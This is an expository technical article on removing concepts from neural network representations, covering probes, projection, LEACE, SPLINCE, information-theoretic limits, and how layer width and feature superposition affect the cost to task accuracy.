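# Where to remove a concept inside a deep network: layer width, entanglement and the cost to the task

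## What it means to remove a concept at a layer

A deep neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on, and the last layer outputs the answer, such as a score for each animal that a photograph might show. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is that layer's representation of the input. Representations usually contain more information than the task needs. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to classify tweets only as positive or negative. A second classifier could predict from the network's representations whether a tweet's author wrote African-American or standard American English, which the study used as a proxy for race. It was right 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

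Concept removal, or concept erasure, is a family of methods for removing information about a target concept from a representation. *MANCE* (2026) describes the usual aim as doing this with as little damage as possible to whatever else the representation encodes. Limiting that damage is the hard part, and how hard it is depends on the layer.

### Layers and their width

Layer width here means how many numbers a layer outputs. A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image recognition, slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces one number at every position it visits, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. The layer's width is therefore the height of the grid times its breadth times the number of channels.

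*An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes M7, a small network for reading handwritten digits that we use as an example here and later. Its 7 by 7 filters never extend past the edge of the image, so each layer removes six rows and six columns from the grid. Each layer also has 48 more channels than the one before.

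| Stage of M7 | Grid | Channels | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 28 × 28 | 1 | 784 |
| Layer 1 | 22 × 22 | 48 | 23,232 |
| Layer 2 | 16 × 16 | 96 | 24,576 |
| Layer 3 | 10 × 10 | 144 | 14,400 |
| Layer 4 | 4 × 4 | 192 | 3,072 |

A final layer turns the last 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per digit. M7's channel count, which is often what people mean when they call a network "wide", grows all the way through. But its width measured in total numbers is greatest at layer 2 and then shrinks, most sharply between layers 3 and 4, where it falls by a factor of almost five. A contraction is a step like this one, where the next layer is much narrower than the current one. A bottleneck layer is a narrow layer that all information must pass through to reach the later layers. Some networks have neither. For example, the common "base" version of BERT, a language model used in many removal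 experiments, outputs 768 numbers per word or word-piece at each of its twelve layers.

### Finding a concept inside a layer

A concept is a property of the input that people can label, such as a picture having stripes, a sentence containing a negation or an applicant being a woman. It may not correspond to any single number in a representation, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use examples to locate it. To find stripes, they collect a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through a trained image classifier, record the representations at one layer and fit a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.

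A linear classifier fitted to a layer's representation in this way is called a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what the middle layers of a network do. If h is the representation and v is a list with one weight for each number in h, the probe computes v·h + b by multiplying each number by its weight, adding the products, and adding a constant b. It classifies the representation as "striped" when the result is positive. The representations for which the result is zero form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues use v as the concept direction because moving a representation along v raises the probe's score for "striped".

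The two sets of photographs together form the concept dataset. Much of its appeal is that it is separate from the task's training data, so nobody has to label stripes in a million training images. It can also be small. In a test on the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures from an image search were enough to represent an arm.

Kim and colleagues then move the representation of each zebra photograph slightly along v and count how often the score for "zebra" rises. They found that stripes matter for zebras, and *FastCAV* (2025) obtained the same result with two different ways of computing the direction. The concept "female" also mattered for the class "apron", and findings like this make people want to remove a concept.

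A concept has its own direction at each layer, so each layer needs its own probe. Probe accuracy can also vary between layers. In Kim and colleagues' networks, colours were easy to detect at every layer, while probes for objects became more accurate towards the output.

A probe's weights can misrepresent a concept's direction because they are fitted only to separate examples with the concept from those without it. Suppose stripes raise the first number in a representation, while bright light raises the first and second equally. The best separator subtracts the second number from the first to cancel out the light, so its direction includes a number unrelated to stripes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose a simpler estimate, the average representation with the concept minus the average without it. They tested both methods on three image datasets in which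 they controlled the concept and so knew its true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, although the probe separated the two groups better. This matters in practice because removing a direction also removes any other information that lies along it.

### Editing a finished network

One way to remove a concept leaves the network's weights alone and changes the numbers that flow through it. Scale v to length one. The product v·h is then the amount of the concept direction present in h, and subtracting that amount gives the edited representation

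h′ = h − (v·h)v.

This operation is a projection that makes v·h′ zero for every input, so the probe that supplied v gives the same output for all of them. The later layers then run on h′.

A single projection often fails to remove a concept, because other directions carry part of it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the projection, each time fitting a new probe to what was left, until no probe beat guessing. They tested this on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. Before the edit, a linear classifier could separate stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent.

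Removing a concept so that no linear probe can recover it is called linear erasure, and the word "linear" is there because of the 85 per cent figure. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that achieves linear erasure in one step with the smallest possible average change to the representation.

Setting the concept component to zero is one option, but it isn't always safe. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that zeroing the race and gender directions could leave some language models, including Google's Gemma-3, unable to produce a valid answer. They instead moved the component to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which did far less harm.

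### Training with a penalty

The other way is to build the removal into training. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a task loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Here it reduces a sum:

task loss + γ × (a measure of how much of the concept the layer carries),

where γ sets how heavily the concept counts.

Elazar and Goldberg obtain the measure from an adversary, a second classifier trained alongside the network. The adversary learns to predict race from the representation, while the encoder (all the layers up to that representation) learns to make it fail. They point out that this objective conflicts with the main task, since an encoder that discards race may also discard useful information. In their experiments, accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 67.4 to 64.7 per cent, but accuracy at detecting whether a tweet mentions another user hardly changed, going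 from 81.2 to 81.5 per cent.

An adversary of this kind needs a race label for examples in the task's own training data. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement in *Deep Concept Removal*. Throughout training, they fit a linear probe to a separate concept dataset and penalise the squared length of the probe's weights v. They reason that the fitted weights shrink to zero if no number in the representation helps to recognise the concept. They describe this choice of penalty as purely heuristic.

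### Which parts of the network can adapt

An edit and a penalty that target the same concept at the same layer may reduce task performance by quite different amounts, because different parts of the network can adjust in each case.

When a representation is edited without further training, the later layers remain fitted to the original version. If they relied on the deleted direction for the task, they lose that input, even where the same information survives elsewhere in the representation and a refitted layer could have used it.

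When Ravfogel and colleagues apply their method to a classifier, they freeze the encoder, edit its output and then retrain only the final linear layer. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) compare two projections that delete the same directions but treat the remaining ones differently, one crudely and one with care for the task. They prove that both projections lead to exactly the same predictions if the final layer is linear, is retrained without any penalty on the size of its weights and has a single best fit. This is because the retrained layer can undo any reshuffling of the information that remains, although it cannot recover what was deleted. Without retraining, the two projections will generally give different predictions, so choosing between them carefully can help. This mostly applies to large language models,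 since retraining even their last layer is often impractical.

A penalty during training gives the network the most freedom to adapt, because the layers before the target layer can change their outputs. These layers can in principle separate task information from the concept, but they can also discard the task information.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows the difference in a model small enough to inspect every number. An encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and an output layer is meant to recover all 16. Because there are more features than numbers, some features must share directions. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis, then removed B in different ways.

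Projecting out B's direction more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output layer to stop reporting B did not change A's error, but B was still in the representation. Resetting one constant in the output layer raised detection of B from 0.50 back to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the encoder was also trained, at the same rate as the output layer, the same reset did not recover any detection of B, and a linear probe's score for B on the four numbers fell from 0.87 to 0.51.

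This is a toy example with the conflict built in, and its training penalised B in the output, whereas the methods above penalise it in the representation. Even when the encoder changed, more flexible predictors still detected some trace of B. But the damage to A under projection follows from geometry, so it will occur in any network where two features share an axis.

### Why people remove concepts

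Much of the work on images concerns spurious correlations, links between a concept and the task label that hold in the training data but not where people use the model. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, so a classifier can score well by recognising grass. Pahde and colleagues deal with band-aids, rulers and pen marks in a widely used collection of skin-lesion images, where any of these can become a shortcut to a diagnosis. Removing such a concept may improve performance on the task, at least on data where the shortcut no longer works.

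Fairness is the other long-standing reason for removing a concept. Karvonen and Marks had language models screen résumés and added realistic details such as a company's name and description of its culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between otherwise matched candidates of different race or gender, despite prompts not to discriminate. Editing the race and gender directions reduced the gap to under 1 per cent in most cases and under 2.5 per cent in all. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by less than 0.5 per cent for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for Gemma-3.

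Removing a concept at a layer may have little effect on task performance, but this isn't guaranteed. Holstege and colleagues describe a system that predicts an applicant's profession from a CV. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender information can also remove information that helps predict the profession.

Researchers also remove a concept to find out whether a network uses it. A probe cannot show this, because a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it still predicted words. Deleting parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7. Deleting information about where phrases end did not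 reduce accuracy, although a probe could read that information with 83 per cent accuracy. In this kind of study, the drop in task performance measures how much the network relies on the concept, so any damage to other concepts distorts the result. The network also has to stay frozen, because retraining would change the behaviour being studied.

The most recent work often aims to suppress unwanted output. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests erasure in an image generator on nudity, the style of Van Gogh and objects such as churches and parachutes. Erasing a concept in this setting can degrade images of other things. In a comparison of methods for erasing objects, *ActErase* (2026) reports that two earlier methods had different problems. STEREO removed its targets thoroughly but spoiled other images, while AdaVD preserved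 other images but removed too little of its targets.

### At which layer, and at what cost

All of these methods require someone to pick a layer, and the choice matters. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the LEACE formula to negation in BERT at each layer in turn. The edit reduced the distance between the representations of closely matched sentences that differ in negation by about 3 per cent at layer 3 and 10 per cent at layer 11, while random edits of matched size barely changed it. The choice mattered more in M7, where accuracy on test digits dropped to 84 per cent when Klochkov and colleagues penalised a concept only at the narrow last layer, and returned to about 98 per cent when they included the widest layer. At which layer should one remove a concept, and how much will the removal reduce performance on the task?

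## What removal takes away besides the concept

Removing a concept can reduce task performance for two reasons. The concept and the task label may be correlated in the data, so removing information about one also removes some information about the other. A layer may also store them in overlapping directions, even if they are unrelated in the data. *MANCE* identifies both causes and attributes the overlap to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. No choice of layer avoids the statistical damage from correlation, but the geometric damage from overlap can be large at one layer and negligible at another.

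### The statistical cost

Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and decides whether each person is a professor. Half the people in this invented dataset are men, and 90 per cent of the men are professors, compared with 10 per cent of the women. Guessing from gender alone is therefore right 90 per cent of the time.

If the classifier's answers must be independent of gender, it has to answer "professor" equally often for men and women, say for 50 of every 100. Since 90 of the 100 men are professors, it misses at least 40 of them. Only 10 of the 100 women are professors, so at least 40 of its 50 positive answers for women are wrong. That makes at least 80 errors among 200 people. A rate other than 50 can shift errors from one group to the other, but it can't bring the total below 80. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60 per cent, even if the classifier is given everyone's profession.

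Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a general lower bound on error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If predictions are independent of the concept, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, meaning the share of each group with a positive label. In the example, that difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average of the two error rates is at least 0.4. The bound holds for every representation and every classifier that uses it, so removing the concept at another layer doesn't lower it. When the label and the concept are independent, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero.

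*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a related limit that does not refer to any task. Call the original representation X, the concept A and the edited representation Z. The mutual information I(Z;X) measures, in bits, how much Z reveals about X. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A),

where H(X|A) is the number of bits that someone who already knows A would still need, on average, to identify X. The proof starts from an identity:

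I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

Perfect erasure makes I(Z;A) zero. The term I(Z;A|X) is also zero because the edit uses only X, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. The remaining term, I(Z;X|A), is the information Z gives about X when A is already known, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about X that remains when A is known.

The paper assumes that the edit can use the representation but not the concept label. It also assumes that representations and concepts each take finitely many values, that there are more possible representations than concept values, and that each representation occurs with only one concept value. Finiteness is an idealisation, since real representations are lists of continuous numbers, but the paper defends it on the grounds that English has finitely many words. The assumption of one concept value per representation is more doubtful, because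 a biography may leave gender unclear, but the proof above doesn't need it.

Perfectly erasing a concept A from a layer's representation X removes at least H(X) − H(X|A), the information that X contained about A. For a two-valued concept, this is at most one bit. That is far less than a layer of several hundred numbers can hold, but a yes-or-no task label also contains at most one bit.

The bound also limits only how many bits survive, not which ones. Suppose there are four equally likely representations, one each for male professors, female professors, men in other jobs and women in other jobs. Identifying one of them takes two bits, or one bit if the gender is known. An edit that merges male with female professors, and men with women in other jobs, hides gender and keeps one bit, the profession. Merging male professors with women in other jobs, and female professors with men in other jobs,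 also hides gender and keeps one bit, but that bit is useless for the task of predicting profession.

Task labels can help an edit preserve the information a task needs. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) compares a nonlinear erasure method with and without them. When the method used the labels, it removed race-related information from representations of tweets with minimal loss in predicting sentiment or mentions of other users. Task performance dropped more noticeably without them, particularly when the encoder was frozen.

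The loss grows gradually as the correlation rises. In a controlled test, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) increased one underlying factor's dependence on the concept in steps while keeping the other factors independent of it. At every step, the concept was undetectable after erasure and the independent factors remained almost perfectly recoverable. The dependent factor was little affected when its dependence was mild, but became harder to recover as the dependence strengthened.

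### Correlation in the concept dataset

The 60 per cent limit applies to data in which profession and gender are correlated. Whether removal is subject to that limit depends on which data define the concept.

Suppose a layer stores profession in one number, y, which is +1 for professors and −1 for everyone else, and gender in another, a, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. Setting a to zero removes that record of gender and leaves y unchanged. But y still predicts gender correctly for 90 per cent of the biographies above, because profession and gender are correlated in them. Making the representation fully independent of gender on those biographies would mean damaging y as well.

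A separate concept dataset can avoid this if half of its men and half of its women are professors. On those examples y contains no information about gender, so setting a to zero achieves complete independence and the classifier keeps its accuracy. Removal then targets the part of the layer that responds to gender itself and leaves intact the features that only correlate with gender in the training data.

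*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that correlations in the data can make a correct edit look like a failure. Its example is a tiny language in which the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One axis of the representation stores grammatical number and the other stores the verb. Deleting the number axis is the right edit, yet the verb axis still carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all there is to know about it. Bringing this figure to zero would require deleting the whole representation. The paper instead evaluates the edit as if the two axes were independent, combining each value on one axis with every value on the other, including combinations that never occur in the language. Under that measure, deleting the number axis alone is the best edit. In real language models, evaluated the same way, LEACE found a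 single direction that held a large share of the information about English verbal number, and removing it left other information relatively intact.

A balanced concept dataset suits someone who wants a classifier to stop using gender as a shortcut, but not someone who must guarantee that nobody can infer gender from the representation, because y still predicts gender correctly nine times out of ten on the original biographies.

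### The geometric cost

Overlap inside a layer can reduce accuracy even when the concept and the label are independent in the data. Let u be the direction along which the task signal varies and v the concept direction, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. A representation containing an amount t of the task signal and an amount c of the concept is

h = t u + c v + noise.

Projecting out v deletes the concept term and the part of u that points along v. The rest of u has length sin θ, where θ is the angle between u and v. This length is 0.87 at 60 degrees, 0.17 at 10 degrees and zero when u and v lie on the same line.

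Without noise, a small angle need not reduce accuracy. At 10 degrees, a refitted classifier can multiply the remaining signal by about 5.8 and recover t exactly. With noise, the multiplication also amplifies the noise. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier, fitted separately before and after the removal, when t is equally often +1 or −1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. In the column for a strongly varying concept, c is also normally distributed, independent of t, with a standard deviation of 5.

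| Angle | Task signal left | Accuracy before, concept constant | Accuracy before, concept varies strongly | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| 30° | 0.50 | 97.7% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| 10° | 0.17 | 97.7% | 65.5% | 63.6% |

At 10 degrees, removing the concept severely harms task performance if the concept was constant, but barely affects it if the concept varied strongly. Strong variation masked the task signal along v, so the classifier already had to ignore that direction, and projection removes little that it could have used.

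Removal can harm the task more when later layers are frozen. Suppose the next layer is frozen and measures the task signal along u. Ignoring noise, it receives t + c cos θ before the removal and t sin² θ afterwards. At 10 degrees, t sin² θ is only 3 per cent of t, which may be too weak for a layer fitted to the signal's original size, even without noise. A frozen layer that reads a direction perpendicular to v gives exactly the same output before and after.

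How much the same projection harms the task depends on the angle between the concept and task directions, the noise, how much the concept varies and what the later layers use. All four can differ between layers, because each layer can turn the two directions towards or away from each other, stretch them or add noise. The correlation between concept and label in the data stays the same across layers.

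Samanta and colleagues prove that some linear edit can delete v and keep u at full length unless the two directions lie on one line, but that any such edit must stretch some representations by a factor of at least 1/sin θ. This minimum is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, so the edit can enlarge noise by the same factor as the refitted classifier. In their toy network with two features in opposite directions, no linear edit could remove one and keep the other, and LEACE damaged the feature they wanted to keep almost as much as plain projection did.

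### LEACE: the smallest edit that equalises the averages

Many different edits can delete a concept's direction, and they vary in how they change the rest of the representation. *LEACE* derives the smallest edit that prevents linear probes from detecting the concept.

A linear probe's output is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its average for a group depends only on the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, every linear probe gives them the same average output. The usual losses for fitting probes are convex, so replacing each output with its group's average never increases the expected loss. When the group averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same output, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant answer. *LEACE* also proves the converse for the standard classification loss: if no linear probe beats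 the best constant answer, the groups' average representations must be equal.

This condition is easy to impose when stated in terms of covariance. The covariance between one number in the representation and membership of a group equals the group's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the number's average in the group and its overall average, so it is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. Keeping linear probes from detecting a concept therefore means setting every covariance between the representation and the concept to zero.

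For a two-valued concept, collect these covariances in a list δ, which points along the difference between the two groups' averages. An edit that multiplies the representation by a matrix P changes δ to Pδ, so it erases the concept if and only if Pδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. The LEACE theorem picks out the one with the smallest average squared distance between the original and edited representations, and shows that the same matrix is best for a whole family of ways to measure distance. With μ as the average representation, the edit is

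r(h) = h − W⁺ Q W (h − μ).

W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Q keeps only the component along the whitened concept direction Wδ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original representation removes the concept.

The formula becomes easier to read for a two-valued concept when Σ, the matrix of covariances among the numbers in h, has an inverse:

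r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how much of the concept is in h, using the weights of a probe fitted by least squares. The formula then subtracts that amount along the difference of averages. It measures the concept with one of the directions that Pahde and colleagues compared and removes it with the other. Plain projection uses a single direction for both, which generally changes the representation more than necessary.

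Applying this to the layer with the two numbers y and a shows what happens when the concept dataset contains the 90 per cent correlation. The average of y is 0.8 for men and −0.8 for women, so LEACE has to change y as well as a. It subtracts a × (0.8, 1) and leaves

(y − 0.8a, 0).

The first number is now 0.2 or −0.2 for the 90 per cent of people whose profession and gender go together, and 1.8 or −1.8 for everyone else. Its sign still predicts profession with 100 per cent accuracy, well above the 60 per cent limit, because LEACE has matched the averages for the two genders without making the representation independent of gender. The sign also agrees with gender for 90 per cent of people, although a probe fitted with a standard convex loss would learn to give a constant answer. The main damage is that the task signal for most people has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so modest noise could obscure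 it. With a balanced concept dataset, LEACE would have left (y, 0), with the task signal intact.

On real biographies, erasing gender did little damage to the task of predicting a person's profession. *LEACE* tested the method on BERT's last layer, where erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3 per cent to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158.

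Deleting fewer directions is also less likely to damage the task. When LEACE was used to remove parts of speech from BERT's representation, it reduced the number of independent directions by 17 out of 768. Twenty rounds of Ravfogel and colleagues' repeated projection reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still detect the concept better than chance. Because LEACE deletes so few directions, it is practical to apply it at every layer in turn.

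### SPLINCE: protecting the task as well

The smallest edit is not always the least harmful to the task, because LEACE makes no use of the task label. Holstege and colleagues add that label in a method called SPLINCE. Let τ be the list of covariances between the representation and the task label. SPLINCE requires

Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ,

so that the edit removes all covariance with the concept and preserves all covariance with the task. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the representation least. A solution exists as long as the concept and task directions do not coincide.

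In the biography example τ is (1, 0.8), because the gender number is also correlated with profession. LEACE reduces this covariance to (0.36, 0). SPLINCE restores it in full by producing

(y − 0.8a) / 0.36 × (1, 0.8).

After SPLINCE, the first number is 0.56 or −0.56 for most people, up from 0.2 after LEACE. But both edits keep only the quantity y − 0.8a. SPLINCE just makes it larger and spreads it over both numbers, so any noise in it grows too.

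The example also shows how correlation in the data can look like overlap in the layer. Profession and gender occupy separate coordinates, at right angles to each other, but the estimates of δ and τ are only 13 degrees apart on the correlated biographies, compared with 90 degrees on the balanced concept dataset. Estimating both directions again on data without the correlation is a useful check before concluding that a layer entangles the two concepts.

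Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on biographies with a fine-tuned BERT, and on toxic comments in English, German and French with a second language model. They varied how often professors were male and how often toxic comments were in English. The test data had no such correlations, so a classifier that relied on them would do badly. After projecting the last layer, they refitted a classifier with a penalty on large weights and measured overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of task label and concept has the lowest. SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and an earlier projection called SAL in the highly imbalanced biography setting. In language models whose last layer stayed frozen, it also removed gender stereotypes while keeping correlated factual information.

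This result depends on the penalty on weights. Without it, a refitted linear layer makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLINCE, by Holstege and colleagues' equivalence theorem. In the biography example, the refitted layer can apply a larger weight to the task signal that LEACE left. A penalty discourages large weights, so SPLINCE helps by keeping the task signal at full size.

SPLINCE preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, which makes most sense at the last layer, where a linear classifier is applied to the representation. Holstege and colleagues work mainly with last-layer representations, and they only conjecture that the useful information lies in directions that covary with the label. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network can combine numbers in the representation nonlinearly, so a number may be essential to the task without covarying with the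 label. SPLINCE does not guarantee that such information is preserved.

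## Why narrow and contracting layers can raise the cost

The geometric cost of removal depends on the angle between the concept and the directions the task needs, and a contraction can change that angle. To explain the trouble at M7's narrow last layer, Klochkov and colleagues speculate that contraction entangles the concept with other features, so it is better to remove the concept earlier. An example with three features shows how this could work.

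### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer stores three features in three separate numbers, so that their directions are at right angles. The next layer has only two numbers. It sends the three features into a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

An input with amounts f₁, f₂ and f₃ of the features now has the representation h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. This is superposition of three features in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small trained networks that arrive at the same triangle. Under the paper's definition, features are in superposition only if some decoder can recover each one. A simple decoder can do so here if only one feature is present and its amount is positive. Measuring h along all three directions gives the full amount for the feature that is present and minus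 half that amount for each of the other two. Replacing the negative numbers with zero then gives the correct amounts. If all three features are present in equal amounts, they cancel to h = 0, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with none of the features.

Let feature 1 be the concept to remove. Removing it before the contraction means setting f₁ to zero, which leaves the other two features unchanged. The contraction then maps them into the plane along w₂ and w₃, and since these are different directions, a linear readout can recover both amounts exactly.

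Removing feature 1 after the contraction means projecting out w₁. This sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves

h′ = (0, (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)).

Features 2 and 3 have each lost 25 per cent of their squared length. The greater problem is that they now lie on a single line and point in opposite directions. The layer has one dimension left for both features, and it holds only their difference, so an input with equal amounts of both looks the same as an input with neither. LEACE does no better if the three features vary independently and equally, because the representation then varies equally in every direction. The whitening step has nothing to correct, and LEACE deletes the same direction as plain projection.

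How much this hurts the task depends on how the layer is read out. Shi and colleagues work out the case of two features that point in opposite directions along one line, each present independently with probability p. A linear readout explains at most half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A readout that also replaces negative numbers with zero makes errors only when both features are present. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and zero at p = 0.5. A removal in the middle of a network may therefore do little harm if nonlinear layers follow and the features rarely coincide. At the last layer, where the readout is usually linear, the same removal can do much more harm.

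The damage is also confined to features that share a subspace with the concept. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions along a third axis. Removing "rock" disturbs "paper" and "scissors" but doesn't affect "heads" or "tails". According to the paper, a network can put unrelated features in the same subspace because they rarely occur in the same input, or related features because their relationship is useful, as with the days of the week. In the second case, the features nearest to a concept are also related to it in meaning.

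### How overlap shrinks with width

Two dimensions are an extreme case. In a layer with m dimensions, suppose an unrelated feature points along a random unit vector u. The squared components of u along any m perpendicular axes add up to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/m. The concept direction v can be one of those axes, so removing v reduces the squared length of u by 1/m on average, and removing k perpendicular directions reduces it by k/m.

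This estimate matters when a method deletes many directions. LEACE deleted 17 of BERT's 768 directions, which would remove about 2 per cent of the squared length of a random feature. Repeated projection deleted 360, which would remove 47 per cent. In a layer of 3,072 numbers, deleting 360 directions would remove only 12 per cent.

A network need not place its features at random, so it might do better. If it has n features and n is no larger than m, they can all be perpendicular and the overlap can be zero. If n is larger than m, the mean squared overlap between different features of length one is at least

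(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The bound comes from the n × n matrix of inner products between all pairs of features. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which for a fixed total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives the bound.

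For the triangle, n = 3 and m = 2, so the bound is 1/4, and no other arrangement of three features in a plane has a lower average cost than the triangle's 25 per cent. As n grows far beyond m, the bound approaches 1/m, the value for random directions, so in a crowded layer a careful arrangement has almost no advantage over a random one. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) checked this with seven sets of random directions in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* and found that the interference between features under the best linear readout was within 0.05 per cent of the bound.

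They then measured interference in 40 published sets of feature directions from trained models and found it was between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the bound. Most of the sets came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. When sparse autoencoders were fitted to an untrained copy of one model, interference was within 0.7 per cent of the bound in all ten layers compared, which suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned. The excess is still small relative to the average interference of about 1/m.

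In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect this geometry to the performance of language models. They trained small networks to compress many features, up to 10,240 in some runs, into m numbers and then reconstruct them. When the networks stored nearly all the features, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. The squared overlaps among the most common features were close to the lower bound, so a typical overlap shrank as the square root of 1/m. Rarer features overlapped more, so a concept chosen for removal may be more entangled than the average suggests if it is rare.

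Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, and took its direction from the final layer, which scores possible next tokens. The mean squared overlap between tokens roughly followed 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that the theory predicts. Shi and colleagues caution that the overlaps describe only that final layer and do not show why error falls throughout the network. The overlaps are also averages over pairs of tokens and cannot replace widening a network and measuring how its concepts overlap.

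### The estimate applied to M7

If directions overlap only at random, removing one from M7's last layer before the classifier should take 1/3,072, or 0.03 per cent, of the squared length of an unrelated feature. In the layer before, which has 14,400 numbers, it should take 0.007 per cent. The contraction raises the expected loss almost fivefold, but both figures are negligible. Adding the largest excess that Borobia and colleagues found gives 0.04 per cent, and removing a hundred directions instead of one gives 3 per cent. None of these losses is nearly large enough to explain why accuracy was 84 per cent when about 98 was possible.

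M7's layer may not be crowded. It is narrow only compared with the layers before it, and it has almost four times as many values as the input image has pixels (784).

The estimate fails because it holds only for unrelated features. How much removal harms the task depends on the overlap between the concept and the few directions that the classifier uses, and training can make that overlap far larger than average at any width. Removal may not have caused all of the lost accuracy, because the test digits have no stripes and a network that kept the stripe concept and relied on it would also do badly.

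### Other sources of overlap

Correlation between concept and label is one way for training to produce a large overlap. In Klochkov and colleagues' training images, the digit determines the angle of the stripes behind it, so the network can use shape and stripes interchangeably. Suppose it comes to rely on a direction that is an equal mix of the two,

u = (shape + stripes)/√2,

where shape and stripes are perpendicular directions of length one. Projecting out the stripes takes half the squared length of u, whether the layer has three dimensions or three million.

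Narrowness may still contribute indirectly. Shi and colleagues discuss small networks in which features that often occur together point in similar directions, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. This happened when the networks had too few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights. A contracting layer could therefore lead a network to merge a concept with the label it accompanies. This version of the entanglement hypothesis is more plausible than random crowding, but it predicts that removing a concept will harm the task mainly when the two are correlated in training.

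A second possibility is that late layers use far fewer dimensions than they have. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to say where the representations of real inputs lie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated it at every layer of six language models. It peaked at about 19 to 22, although each layer's representation had between 768 and 2,048 numbers, and shrank again towards the last layer. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar pattern in two image classifiers, where the first layers increased the intrinsic dimension and the last ones reduced it. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises earlier measurements in which the final layer's intrinsic dimension was at least ten times smaller than its width. Networks with a lower intrinsic dimension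 in that layer also tended to be more accurate on test data, so this compression seems to be part of learning the task well.

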